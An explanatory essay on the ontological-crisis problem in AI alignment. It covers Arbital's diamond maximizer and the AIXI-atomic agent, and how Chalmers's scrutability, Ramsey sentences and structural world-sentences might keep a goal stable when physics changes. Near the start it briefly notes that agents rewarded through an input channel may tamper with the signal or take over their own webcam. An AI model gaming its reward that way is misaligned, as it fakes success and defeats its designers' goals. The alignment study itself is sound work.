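# Structural descriptions of the world as an anchor for AI goals when fundamental physics changes

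## Goals stated in the terms of physics, and what scrutability means

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces the world model in which its goal was defined. A world model is the agent's representation of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict the results of its actions and judge how good they would be. The clearest case is a goal that programmers have written in the terms of a physical theory that turns out to be false. Physicists have rebuilt their picture of matter more than once since 1900, and a capable AI may do so again. A possible remedy comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in *Constructing the World* (2012) that a limited vocabulary is enough to settle every truth about the world, and that this vocabulary may not need to include the terms of physics.

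Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, illustrated the problem with an agent that is taught classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In its world model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the programmer can write a utility function (a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for better) that takes this movement as its input. The agent then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are neither sharply bounded nor fundamental, and its new world model may not refer to them. If it doesn't, the utility function lacks its input, and the agent cannot rank its plans until that input is translated into the new model's terms.

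Physicists went through the same change of theory and kept the word "temperature", so a sensible translation exists, but the agent has no procedure for finding it. De Blanc proposed a procedure for models with finitely many states, and called it ad hoc.

One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's inputs, since a camera delivers the same kind of data whatever theory of matter the agent holds. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximizing the signal from a reward channel. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, but these too assign value to the history of the agent's actions and inputs. De Blanc found the approach unsatisfactory because people build agents to bring about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy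 for those changes, and an agent may learn to tamper with it. A goal about something outside the agent has to be defined in terms of the agent's world model, so changes to the model affect the goal too.

### An agent that counts carbon atoms

Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, examines the problem using a simple goal, making as much diamond as possible, so that a failure can't be blamed on the subtlety of human values. *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The agent may use unlimited computing power, but Arbital still lists writing its program as an open problem.

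Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why AIXI is not a useful starting point. AIXI's hypotheses can be any computer programs that take in the agent's actions and predict its sense data. A programmer can interpret a program's output, because it has to match the bits coming from a webcam. But inside, the program may hold a model of the world accurate to the atom in a format that nobody has a rule for reading, and then nobody can count the diamonds in the model. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would not help either, since it could get those by taking over its own webcam.

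The next idea is to fix the format of the agent's hypotheses in advance. In Arbital's example, programmers who know the chemistry of atoms but nothing of nuclei build an agent, AIXI-atomic, whose every hypothesis is a simulated universe of indivisible atoms. (A companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, allows up to 10^100 particles.) Each atom is a token with a number for its element, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The programmers can then write the goal by hand, as a count of the 6s whose list holds exactly four other 6s. Arbital also assumes that the simulated physics reproduces everything the programmers have observed so far, with ad hoc rules where necessary, and that the agent knows how to read its own webcam data off each simulated universe.

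AIXI-atomic scores an action *a* by summing over all its hypotheses *h*:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | data) × D(*h*, *a*)

P(*h* | data) is the probability of hypothesis *h* given what the agent has seen, and D(*h*, *a*) is the amount of diamond that action *a* would produce if *h* were true. As with AIXI, simpler hypotheses have higher prior probability.

When the agent runs in the real universe, it meets evidence for nuclei. Its hypotheses include no universe with nuclei, so it gives such universes probability zero, and no evidence can raise that, because updating only multiplies a probability by some factor. Ordinary atomic universes, in which the matter in front of the webcam is just what it looks like, predict the wrong results and become improbable. The agent is left with atomic universes that produce the right webcam data indirectly. The simplest of these contains an enormous computer,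 built out of indivisible atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent has no better candidate, absurd as this one sounds, because the laws of quantum physics make a fairly short program, far shorter than a separate exception to classical physics for every experiment.

Under the hypothesis that the agent's world is a computer simulation, a diamond on the laboratory bench is a pattern in the computer's memory. The counting rule does not count it, because the rule counts atom tokens, and those are all outside the simulation, in the computer's hardware and whatever universe surrounds it. So the agent chooses actions based on how they might affect the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Arbital acknowledges that it is not obvious how the agent would then behave.

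Broadening the agent's hypotheses to include nuclei and giving it more evidence would improve its beliefs but not correct its goal. *Ontology identification* considers an agent whose hypotheses include universes with other laws of physics, but whose handwritten utility function returns 0 for them because it finds no carbon tokens there. Suppose this agent gives the nuclear universe a probability of 0.999999 and the atomic computer the remaining 0.000001. Turning a whole planet into diamond, with no effect outside the supposed computer, scores 0.999999 × 0 = 0. An action that would add a single properly bonded carbon atom in the universe outside scores 0.000001 × 1, so the agent prefers it. Any other constant in place of 0 would cancel out when the agent compares the two actions. A universe that the agent values at a constant therefore affects its choices no more than a universe with probability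 zero, which is why Arbital treats as exact the metaphor that the agent cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

Defining an agent's goal in terms of quarks or quantum fields makes the same mistake as defining it in terms of the chemistry of 1900, which nobody would do now. People have known about quantum fields for less than a century. A physics-vocabulary anchor is any definition of a goal in the terms of one particular physical theory.

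### The rebinding problem

A person using common sense would respond differently to the discovery of the nucleus, deciding that carbon atoms had always contained six protons and continuing to count those atoms. Arbital calls getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem, and its main article reports no candidate formula for it.

Rebinding is difficult partly because it can force a choice of values. An agent that knows about neutrons can ask whether carbon-14, which has eight neutrons instead of the usual six, counts as carbon when making a diamond. It forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier. Arbital's definition includes carbon-14 by allowing "any number of neutrons", but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written that. Arbital compares the carbon-14 question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know everything about the chimpanzee's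 brain and abilities and still have to decide how much to care about a creature with some parts of a human mind but not others. Asking the programmers may not solve the problem either, because the agent's goal would have to specify what a programmer is. If it specifies something made of carbon atoms, the same problem arises again.

Besides not knowing what carbon ultimately is, the programmers may not know how the agent represents the world. A realistic agent would not model an airplane atom by atom. It would think in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it would revise either representation when it found a more efficient one. According to Arbital, the agent's representation of diamonds can be expected to change well before the agent discovers any new physics. Even with a definition of carbon that held under every future theory, the programmers would still have to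 find the part of the world model that the definition refers to, and the model's format would keep changing. To do that, they would at least need to know what they were looking for, which is a question about meaning.

### Scrutability

Before physicists discovered the nucleus, chemists knew carbon as the main ingredient of charcoal, graphite and diamond, and as an element that typically forms four bonds. When they learned what carbon atoms contain, they took the discovery to be about the same element. Competence with a word seems to include the ability to work out what it applies to, given enough information about the world. Chalmers's notion of scrutability is a way to make this ability precise.

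A truth is scrutable from a set of other truths if an ideal reasoner could know, without further evidence, that it holds if they do. For example, someone might describe the contents of a glass, without using "water" or any near synonym, as a clear, drinkable liquid composed of H2O molecules, the same stuff that falls as rain and fills the lakes around here. Anyone who understands the word "water" can conclude from this description that there is water in the glass. They need evidence or testimony to know that the description is true, but not to know that *if* it is true, there is water in the glass. Philosophers call this second kind of knowledge a priori.

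The ideal reasoner is based on an intellect imagined by Pierre-Simon Laplace, which could work out the whole course of the universe from the forces in nature and the positions of all its parts. Chalmers keeps the unlimited powers of reasoning but gives the reasoner more to start from, so physics doesn't have to be deterministic. He calls this starting point a base, which is a limited vocabulary, or the truths stated in it, from which all other truths are meant to be scrutable. In his *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, Chalmers requires that a limited base use expressions from only a small number of families and contain no trivializing device, such as a single number that encodes the entire state of the world.

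Chalmers begins from a base called PQTI, which Chalmers and Jackson (2001) construct in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*. P is the set of microphysical truths, stated in the language of a completed physics, and the fundamental laws. In the 2012 book, P also covers the physical properties of large objects. Q is the set of phenomenal truths, which specify what it is like to be each conscious subject at each time. Chalmers and Jackson add Q because whether a thing is red or hot arguably depends on the experiences it causes, and many philosophers deny that physics alone implies anything about experience.

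T is a "that's all" clause, which states that the world contains only what the rest of the base implies. It is needed because everything in P and Q could also be true of a world that contained angels, so a reasoner who had only P and Q could not conclude that there are none. I is the indexical part, which consists of a truth that identifies the speaker ("I am such-and-such a person") and one that identifies the present time. Suppose the universe contains two planets, one with H2O in its oceans and the other with a liquid that looks and behaves the same but has a different composition, XYZ. Without I, a complete description of the universe would include both planets but would not settle which liquid is water, because that depends on which planet the speaker lives on.

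Chalmers pictures the whole base as a machine called the Cosmoscope. Donaldson (2014), in a review of *Constructing the World*, likens it to a science-fiction version of Google Maps. The user can zoom in on any region to see how matter is distributed there, enter a virtual reality to learn what any experience is like, and simulate what would have happened under other conditions. The user could find out whether a glass on the far side of the planet holds water, without needing a label that reads "water", by examining the liquid's composition and behaviour, checking how it would look and taste, and comparing it with the liquid in the lakes nearby.

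Scrutability is a weaker relation than definition. Philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier described a man, Smith, who has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but readers can tell that it is not knowledge. They can tell this from a description that never mentions knowledge, even though decades of work have produced no agreed definition for them to apply. Jackson is more hopeful than Chalmers that finite definitions exist. If they do not, the scrutability of truths about diamond still guarantees that an ideal reasoner could pick out the diamonds, but it does not guarantee that a programmer could write code that does the same.

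Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker dispute the claim that PQTI is enough, denying that microphysical truths imply truths about water or life a priori. Chalmers treats hard cases such as mathematics and morality separately. A goal such as making diamonds requires the claim to hold only for carbon and similar things.

### Primary and secondary intension

The two liquids also show that "water" has two kinds of meaning, and confusing them would spoil a goal. A scenario is a complete way the world might turn out to be, for all anyone can know without evidence. The clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes is H2O in one scenario and XYZ in another. Before chemistry, nobody could say which scenario was actual, but speakers were already in a position to judge that water is whichever of the two the liquid turns out to be. A term's primary intension is the pattern of what it picks out in each scenario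 if that scenario turns out to be actual.

The secondary intension comes in once the question of what is actual has an answer. Given that the liquid around us is H2O, one can ask what would have been the case if the oceans had held XYZ instead. Most philosophers since Saul Kripke would answer that the oceans would then have held something other than water. The secondary intension is what a term picks out in other possible worlds, once the actual world has fixed its referent. Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, lays out the possibilities for "water" in a grid:

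| | Referent in the H2O world | Referent in the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
| If the H2O world is actual | H2O | H2O |
| If the XYZ world is actual | XYZ | XYZ |

The primary intension is the diagonal, from H2O at the top left to XYZ at the bottom right, where we take each world in turn as actual. The secondary intension is a single row, which for us is the top one. A speaker needs chemistry to know which row applies, but can work out the diagonal with only a grasp of the word and enough thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* explains that theorists such as Chalmers and Jackson hope to isolate an a priori aspect of meaning in this way.

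An agent that is unsure about physics is in the same position as a speaker who lived before chemistry. Its hypotheses are ways the actual world might be, so its goal should follow the primary intension. AIXI-atomic's counting rule agrees with the primary intension of "diamond" in universes of indivisible atoms and differs from it in all others. Where the programmers' word would pick out structures of six-proton nuclei, the rule returns zero. On this view, the rebinding problem is the problem of giving the agent the whole primary intension instead of its value in one kind of scenario. The primary intension may have gaps. Chalmers and Jackson allow that some concepts have no determinate application in scenarios very far from what speakers take for granted, and a sufficiently strange physics might be such a scenario for "carbon".

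A more immediate obstacle is that the agent needs a description of each scenario to use the primary intension, and the P in PQTI is a description in the language of a completed physics, which nobody has. Chalmers and Jackson assume that P will include or imply truths about the position, velocity and mass of microscopic things. From these they infer the shape, composition and behaviour of larger bodies, then add Q to infer how those bodies appear, and so reach truths about water. If a later theory has no place for mass or position, a goal that rests on P has the same problem as any other goal anchored in the vocabulary of physics. In his lecture slides, *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, Chalmers suggests that P is itself scrutable from something more basic, such as its Ramsey sentence, which replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that does the following". Can the physical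 terms in the base be replaced with something that a change in physics would not affect?

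## Ramsey sentences and the replacement of physical terms by roles

The usual method for replacing physical terms comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who suggested in 1929 that variables could replace the new terms in a theory. Rudolf Carnap developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) made it a general way of defining such terms. People learn a word like "mass" from a theory about what mass does. The things mass does, according to the theory, make up its role, and whatever in the world does them is the realizer. Ramsey's method replaces the word "mass" with a variable but keeps the description of its role.

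Lewis divides a theory's vocabulary into T-terms, which the theory introduces, and O-terms, which people already understood before it. For Lewis, "bigger than", "because" and "it is a law that" can all be O-terms. Carnap had wanted O-terms to be words for observable things, but Lewis doubted that any such special language exists. The method removes only T-terms, so the choice of O-terms determines which terms are left to define a goal.

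A toy theory of mass shows the procedure. Call it T(mass):

> Every body has a fixed amount of mass, and the force on a body always equals its mass multiplied by its acceleration.

"Mass" is the T-term here, while "body", "force" and "acceleration" are O-terms. To form the Ramsey sentence, one replaces "mass" with a variable and adds "there is" at the front:

> There is a quantity *m* such that every body has a fixed amount of *m*, and the force on a body always equals its amount of *m* multiplied by its acceleration.

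In symbols, T(mass) has become ∃*m* T(*m*).

All of the theory's predictions also follow from its Ramsey sentence. Suppose that a certain push accelerates a red ball twice as much as a blue one. According to the original theory, the blue ball has twice the mass, so any other push, applied equally to both, will also accelerate the red ball twice as much. That prediction does not contain the word "mass", and it follows from the Ramsey sentence too, because the blue ball must have twice as much of *m*, whatever *m* is.

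The same holds for every consequence one can state in O-terms. If mass fits the role, then something does, so the theory implies its Ramsey sentence, and anything that follows from the Ramsey sentence follows from the theory. Conversely, suppose that T(mass) implies a statement S that does not contain "mass". The proof can use nothing about mass except that it satisfies T, so it would work for anything else that satisfied T. S is therefore true if anything satisfies T, which means the Ramsey sentence implies S.

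The Ramsey sentence can't fix the meaning of "mass", since the word does not occur in it. Carnap used a second sentence for that, now called the Carnap sentence: ∃*m* T(*m*) → T(mass), or "if anything plays the mass role, mass does". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* explains that the two sentences together are logically equivalent to the original theory, but that the Carnap sentence alone implies nothing in the O-terms beyond truths of logic. A suitable referent for "mass" will make the Carnap sentence true however the world turns out. If something fits the role, "mass" can refer to it, and if nothing does, the conditional is true because its "if" part is false.

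Carnap had thus separated a claim about the world from a convention about a word, and evidence can refute only the claim. A goal that mentions mass needs the same separation. The Ramsey sentence belongs in the agent's world model, where the agent should revise it as evidence comes in. The link between word and role belongs in the definition of the goal and should not change with discoveries in physics.

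### Defining several terms together

Physical terms usually arrive in groups, and defining them one at a time seems to lead in a circle. Lewis discusses a theory that explains how a machine works by listing its internal states. Imagine, for example, a vending machine that nobody has opened. Its users suppose that it has two states, A and B. In state A, a coin puts the machine into state B and nothing comes out. In state B, a coin puts it back into state A and a drink comes out. Each state is therefore explained in terms of the other.

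The circle disappears when variables replace both names at once. The Ramsey sentence is then: there are states *x* and *y* such that a coin takes the machine from *x* to *y* without a drink, and from *y* to *x* with one. Only coins, drinks, states and their effects remain. Lewis defines the names by their places in the pair that fits:

A = the *x* such that, for some *y*, the pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ and no other satisfies the theory.

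B is the second member of the same pair. A theory with twenty new terms works the same way, with a list of twenty in place of the pair. Chalmers applies this method to physics in *Revelation, Humility, and the Structure of the World*, turning T(mass, charge, ...) into "there are properties P1, P2, ... such that T(P1, P2, ...)".

Suppose a mechanic now opens the machine and finds a lever. When the lever is up, a coin pushes it down. When it is down, the next coin releases a drink and the lever springs back up. If no other states of the machine behave this way, it follows that state A is the state of the lever being up. Lewis argued that such identities, which philosophers of science called bridge laws, can follow from the new theory together with the definitions of the old terms, in which case anyone who accepts the new theory must accept them too. Many philosophers of science had regarded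 them as extra hypotheses that scientists adopt to make their theories simpler.

This nearly solves the rebinding problem. An agent with the goal of keeping the machine in state A could learn about the lever and work out what to do without anyone supplying a translation. The deduction requires that the old theory was right about the machine. Lewis acknowledged that new theories correct old ones more often than they leave them intact, and after a correction nothing may fit the old role exactly.

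### How many things fit the role

Because Lewis's definition includes the words "and no other", a theory's terms refer only if exactly one list of things satisfies the theory, and they then refer to the things on that list. If no list does, Lewis holds that the terms refer to nothing, as with "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Carnap and Lewis disagree about a theory that several lists satisfy. In Carnap's final version, a theoretical term means "*an* X that fits the role", and some unspecified choice determines which X. In Lewis's version, it means "*the* X that fits the role", so if two things fit, the term refers to neither and the theory is false.

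Lewis thought an arbitrary choice between realizations would do no justice to our impression that we understand the terms of a true theory. He thought scientists could reasonably hope to avoid theories with more than one realization. His claim was that a good theory probably doesn't have two realizations in fact, not that it could never have had two. The O-terms keep their ordinary meanings, which excludes many would-be realizers. Lewis proposed testing his account by finding out what people would say if they came to believe that two different lists satisfied a theory. If they called the theory false, that would support his account, and if they called it true, that would support Carnap's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis gave up the general assumption of uniqueness in later work.

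Neither answer works well for an agent's goal. On Carnap's account, the agent could pursue whichever realizer it settled on, and on Lewis's, it would have nothing to pursue. The programmers would do better to describe the role in enough detail that only one thing fits it. But added detail makes the theory stronger, and as Lewis also pointed out, a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none.

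The role that defines a physical term also should not include everything true of the thing the term refers to. In *Carnap's Second Aufbau and David Lewis's Aufbau* (2020), Chalmers considers defining mass by its role in a complete description of the world. That description would include how mass is distributed across the universe, which nobody needs to know to understand the word. He suggests taking the role from a core theory instead, so that mass is roughly whatever plays a certain inertial role in Newtonian physics.

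### Charge and the word "actually"

In his slides *From the Aufbau to the Canberra Plan*, Chalmers applies the method to electric charge. He begins by listing what charge does:

- Charge is a quantitative property that can take positive or negative values.
- Things with opposite charges attract each other, in a certain way.
- Things with charges of the same sign repel each other, in a certain way.

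Chalmers leaves the list open for further clauses. He abbreviates the whole role as P, so that P(charge) is the theory, and "*x* has charge" becomes:

∃φ (P(φ) & φ(*x*))

In words, there is a property φ that plays the charge role, and *x* has φ.

The three clauses don't pick out a single property, because magnetic poles also come in two kinds, with opposite poles attracting and like poles repelling. Further clauses about the forces' strength and what else they affect would exclude magnets, but would not settle which charge is positive, since swapping all the signs leaves the attractions and repulsions unchanged. A programmer who cared about the sign would have to tie it to some particular thing, such as the charge a glass rod acquires when rubbed with silk.

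Chalmers's sentence is informative because "attract" and "repel" keep their meanings. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, start from a similar law, that any positively charged thing and any negatively charged thing attract each other, but they replace "attract" too:

∃X ∃Y ∃Z ∀*x* ∀*y* [(X*x* & Y*y*) → Z(*x*, *y*)]

The sentence "There are properties X and Y and a relation Z such that anything with X bears Z to anything with Y" is no longer about electricity. It is true if X is being a teaspoon, Y is being a planet and Z is the relation of being smaller than. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that replacing every term in a larger theory leads to a similar triviality.

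The formula for "*x* has charge" needs one more change before anyone uses it to talk about what might have been. Imagine a possible world in which charge is absent and some other property makes things attract and repel in the same pattern. By the formula, things in that world have charge, because they have a property that plays the charge role there. Many philosophers would say instead that they have something else that behaves like charge. Chalmers's remedy is to add the word "actually":

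∃φ (φ(*x*) & actually P(φ))

Now *x* has charge if it has the property that plays the charge role in the actual world, regardless of which property plays that role in the world under discussion. Philosophers call this step rigidification because it keeps a term's referent fixed across possible worlds. In Lewis's account, a term like "charge" refers in each possible world to whatever uniquely plays the role there. He had already warned of the ambiguity and advised keeping track of whether a speaker means the property that plays the role in that world or the one that plays it in ours.

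Both formulas give "charge" the same primary intension. If the imagined world turned out to be the actual one, "actually" would apply to it, and "charge" would refer to the other property. Pettit (2004) describes the referent of such terms as depending on the world relative to which "actually" is interpreted. The formulas differ in secondary intension, which only the version with "actually" holds constant once the actual world has fixed the referent.

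An agent needs both kinds of evaluation. It is unsure which of its hypotheses is true, so it has to interpret "actually" separately under each one. Within each hypothesis, it compares the possible results of its actions, and the referent should stay the same across those results. Suppose programmers define diamond as the hardest material that people dig out of the ground. Without "actually", the agent could meet its goal by emptying the diamond mines, so that some more plentiful mineral came to fit the description. With "actually", it has to find out which material fits the description and then make more of that material. The description would also need a date, since the actual world includes the agent's future actions.

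### A Ramsey sentence for diamond

Arbital suggests that programmers who understood the format of an agent's world model could look for carbon by its structure. They would search for a kind of thing, W, that consists of smaller parts of three kinds, X, Y and Z, with six of each. Shared Xs would bind each W to four others like it, arranged in a tetrahedron. The Ws are carbon atoms, and the Xs, Ys and Zs are electrons, protons and neutrons. With a few repairs, this search description becomes a Ramsey sentence that replaces four terms together:

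> There are kinds of thing W, X, Y and Z such that every W is made of six Ys and some number of Zs, with six Xs near them; Ws can bind to each other by sharing Xs; and some Ws are each bound to exactly four other Ws at the corners of a surrounding tetrahedron.

The amount of diamond is the number of Ws bound in the last way. The sentence allows any number of Zs because a requirement of six would exclude carbon-13, which makes up about one percent of the carbon on Earth. Counting the Xs requires a convention for shared electrons. An atom inside a diamond has two electrons to itself and shares eight with its neighbors, so it has six only if each shared electron counts as half.

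More than one kind of thing might satisfy the sentence. Antimatter carbon would have six antiprotons in place of protons and positrons in place of electrons, and should form crystals of the same shape. If such a crystal existed anywhere in the universe, the sentence would have two realizations, and by Lewis's rule "carbon" would refer to nothing. The programmers could prevent this by adding that the charcoal in a certain drawer consists mostly of Ws. This addition serves the same purpose as the indexical truths in PQTI, which locate the speaker. The sentence also depends on a fairly strict understanding of "kind". If any collection counted as a kind, the carbon atoms in Africa could serve as the Ws.

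The opposite risk is that nothing fits the description. This happens in the universes of AIXI-atomic, the agent whose hypotheses contained only indivisible atoms. The new sentence still assumes that atoms have parts, even though it no longer uses the words "proton" and "electron". Nothing in these universes is made of Xs, Ys and Zs, so nothing in them counts as carbon, just as nothing counted as carbon under the old counting rule in universes with nuclei.

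A chemist working before the discovery of the nucleus could have written the weaker sentence "There is a kind of thing W that is the main ingredient of charcoal, graphite and diamond, and a W typically forms four bonds." An indivisible atom fits this sentence in one kind of universe, and an atom with six protons in its nucleus fits it in the other. An agent with this definition could have kept its goal when it learned about nuclei, provided it could recognize charcoal, graphite and bonds under each hypothesis. The method does not require a professional theory. Lewis, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, applied it to common-sense psychology, and Chalmers's slides extend it to water, which is whatever actually plays the water role.

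The chemist's sentence achieves this by relying on more everyday words, and those need definitions too. The nuclear sentence has fewer of them, but it is not free of physics either:

| Words in the nuclear sentence | Type of vocabulary |
|---|---|
| "there are", "every", "some", "exactly", "six", "four", "other" | Logical and mathematical |
| "kind", "thing", "made of" | General terms for objects, types and parts |
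| "smaller", "near", "around", "corners of a tetrahedron" | Spatial |
| "bound", "sharing" | Physical |

We can replace the physical words in another round. Two atoms are bound if, roughly, they tend to stay close together and resist being separated, a definition that replaces a chemical term with causal and spatial ones. "Sharing" an electron would need a similar account of how one particle helps to hold two others together. The spatial words are harder to replace, because the sentence distinguishes diamond from other arrangements of carbon partly by shape.

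Chalmers recommends repeating the procedure, so that the O-terms kept in one round become the T-terms replaced in the next. In *Primitive Concepts*, he considers what might be left once every term specific to microphysics has been replaced. His candidates are words for space and time, for perceptible qualities such as red, for causes and laws, and for logic and mathematics. He then asks which of these could also be replaced.

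## The structural base that Chalmers proposes

In chapter 7 of *Constructing the World*, Chalmers tries to make PQTI smaller. He takes one family of words at a time and asks whether an ideal reasoner could recover the truths stated in those words from the rest of the base. If so, he can remove that family. The slides of *Constructing the World Lecture 5* (2010), from his earlier John Locke Lectures at Oxford, list the steps in order.

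Chalmers first removes the physical properties of large objects from P, because a reasoner who knew what every particle was doing could work out what objects such as tables were doing. He also leaves out a separate list of what would have happened under other conditions, because the laws of nature settle that. He then uses Ramsey's method to eliminate "charge", "spin" and the other terms of microphysics, which still leaves words like "mass", "red", "near" and "cause".

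### Mass, color and space

Chalmers next removes color words from the base. A reasoner who knows everything about the surfaces of objects, and which properties of those surfaces cause which experiences, can tell which things are red, since a thing is red if it has the sort of property that normally causes reddish experiences. Chalmers treats mass in a similar way. People knew that some things were heavier than others long before they had a theory of gravity, so the role of mass includes causing experiences of heaviness as well as resisting acceleration.

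In a later paper, *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers distinguishes the everyday concept of mass, which depends partly on how heavy things feel, from mass\*, which is defined without reference to experience as whatever property actually plays the mass role in the laws of physics. He thinks that a single property plays both roles in our world, so "mass" and "mass\*" refer to the same thing, but nobody can know this a priori. If the property that makes things feel heavy turned out not to be the one that resists acceleration, a programmer who had given an agent a goal that mentions mass would have to decide which property the agent should track.

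Words for space are harder to remove. Chalmers believes that distance, too, is whatever plays a certain role in how things move and interact and in causing experiences of distance. The philosophers George Bealer and Terry Horgan hold that people grasp spatial properties directly, a view Chalmers calls respectable. If they are right, spatial words have to stay in the base. Chalmers treats words for time like words for space, though more tentatively. If he is right about both, the Ramsey sentence for diamond no longer needs "near" and "tetrahedron", and the base needs only words for laws and causes, for experience, and for logic and mathematics, and a few others such as "I" and "now".

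Removing words one family at a time may leave a gap in the argument. Leuenberger (2019), in *Structural problems for reductionism*, points out that many truths mix words from different families. A reasoner who can recover every truth stated only in color words or only in mass words might learn that something is red and that something has a mass of one kilogram, without learning whether any one thing has both properties. Each mixed sentence needs its own argument, and Leuenberger argues that Chalmers's method cannot always supply one.

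Leuenberger objects that success with each family doesn't prove success with everything, but offers no counterexample to Chalmers's conclusion. A reasoner who knows the whole base may well be able to tell which red things have a mass of one kilogram. Leuenberger suggests that Carnap's method of definition has better prospects. This is plausible because a definition lets a reader replace a word regardless of the other words in the sentence. The goal of making diamond is also a mixed sentence, combining an element, a kind of bond and a shape. Programmers therefore have a reason to want something close to Lewis's definitions, even if scrutability would be enough for an ideal reasoner.

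### Which words may stay

The replacement must leave some non-logical words in place, because a description without any is true of almost anything, as Newman showed. Chalmers therefore needs a test for which words may stay. In his slides *From the Aufbau to the Canberra Plan*, he calls a concept transparent if having it puts a person in a position to know what it refers to. "Water" is not transparent, since speakers needed chemistry to learn that it refers to H2O.

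The *Glossary* describes the test as a comparison between a speaker and a duplicate elsewhere who has the same inner workings and experiences. Both use a word without relying on experts to settle what it means. If the word could still refer to different things for the two speakers, Chalmers calls it Twin-Earthable, after Hilary Putnam's story about a planet with XYZ instead of H2O in its lakes. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" is not.

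"Charge" fails the test because, if another property played the charge role in the twin's universe, the twin's word would refer to that property. *Scrutability, Supervenience, and Grounding* (2012), an excursus in the printed book, reaches the same conclusion about "spin". Such words are unsuitable for the base because it has to describe every scenario before anyone knows which one is actual. A reasoner who read that a scenario contained charge would learn only that something there played the charge role, which the Ramsey sentence already states.

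Words for experience pass almost automatically because the twin has the same experiences by definition. When both speakers talk about what it is like for them to see red, they mean the same quality. This assumes that the quality is more than a role in the brain. A philosopher who thinks that seeing red is just being in a state with certain causes and effects could replace the words for experience along with the rest.

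The case for "law" is less secure. The twin may live under different laws, but Chalmers finds it plausible that both speakers mean the same thing by "law". On this view, being a law has no hidden composition that could vary between universes, as the composition of the liquid in the lakes could. Someone might reply that being a law could consist in different things in the two universes, in which case "law" would be no better than "charge". Chalmers asks what it takes to grasp a primitive concept, and suggests that causal and nomic concepts may be the hardest case. At first he leaves open whether the basic word should be "cause", "law" or a term for one event's dependence on another. In the 2010 lectures he settles on "it is a law of nature that" and recovers causes from laws.

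A word that passes the test may stay in the base but doesn't have to. "Friend" arguably passes, but the base can leave it out and describe how two people feel about and treat each other instead. "I" and "now" fail, since the twin's "I" refers to the twin, but Chalmers makes an exception for them because the base still has to locate the speaker. He adds "this experience" for cases where "I" and "now" don't identify what the speaker has in mind.

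### Chalmers's world-sentence

The final lecture, *Constructing the World Lecture 6* (2010), describes what a complete account of the world in this vocabulary would contain. Written out in words, with most of the detail missing, it would go something like this:

> There are fundamental things *x*, *y*, *z* and so on, and fundamental properties and relations *P*, *Q*, *R* and so on. *x* has *P*, *y* has *Q*, *x* bears *R* to *y*, and so on through the whole pattern. It is a law of nature that anything with *P* that bears *R* to something with *Q* changes in a certain way, and there are such-and-such other laws. Some of the other properties are experiences, such as the experience of seeing red. There are no other fundamental things, properties or relations. I am the one having these experiences, and this experience is happening now.

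The second sentence would be immensely long, because it would have to cover the whole history of the universe, but none of the sentences contains a word from physics. A reasoner would first use the laws and the experiences to work out which relations are spatial and temporal. The reasoner would then work out what causes what from the laws and properties, and what people think and want from these causes and the experiences. Everything else is supposed to follow. For example, the reasoner would identify charge as the property whose laws make things that have it attract and repel each other in the right way, and carbon as the thing with the right parts and bonds.

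The word "fundamental" also replaces PQTI's "that's all" clause, because it is enough to add that nothing is fundamental except what the sentence has already listed. If an angel existed, it would either be fundamental or consist of fundamental things, so it would have to be on the list or follow from it.

### The world-sentences of Carnap and Lewis

Chalmers took the idea of a world-sentence from Carnap, whose *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928) aimed to describe the whole world in the vocabulary of logic. Carnap used a railway map as an example. One can describe the map by naming its stations, such as Vienna and Prague, or by listing which stations are on the same line. One can also give only the shape of the network, without naming the stations or the relation between them. Carnap wanted to describe the world in this last way because he thought only structure was fully objective.

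He began with a single relation, R, which holds between two of a person's experiences when the person remembers one as similar to the other. A toy world with three experiences would have the world-sentence:

∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* (R*xy* & R*yz* & ¬R*xz* & ...)

In words, there are three things, the first bears R to the second and the second to the third, but the first does not bear R to the third. Near the end of the book, Carnap replaced R with a variable, just as Ramsey's method would, and noticed that the result was far too easy to satisfy. He therefore required the relation to be a natural one, as opposed to an arbitrary set of pairs. With N for "natural", the sentence becomes:

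∃*r* ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* (N(*r*) & *r*(*x*, *y*) & *r*(*y*, *z*) & ¬*r*(*x*, *z*) & ...)

Carnap held that naturalness was itself a concept of logic. Chalmers reports that few people have believed this, and that Carnap seems to have been embarrassed by it, since he told readers they could skip those sections.

Lewis's world-sentence is about points in space and time. In Chalmers's simplified version, *d*₁ is a relation of distance in space, *d*₂ is one of distance in time, and *m* and *c* are variables in place of "mass" and "charge":

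∃ natural properties *m*, *c* ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* (*d*₁(*x*, *y*) & *d*₂(*y*, *z*) & *m*(*x*) & *c*(*y*) & ...)

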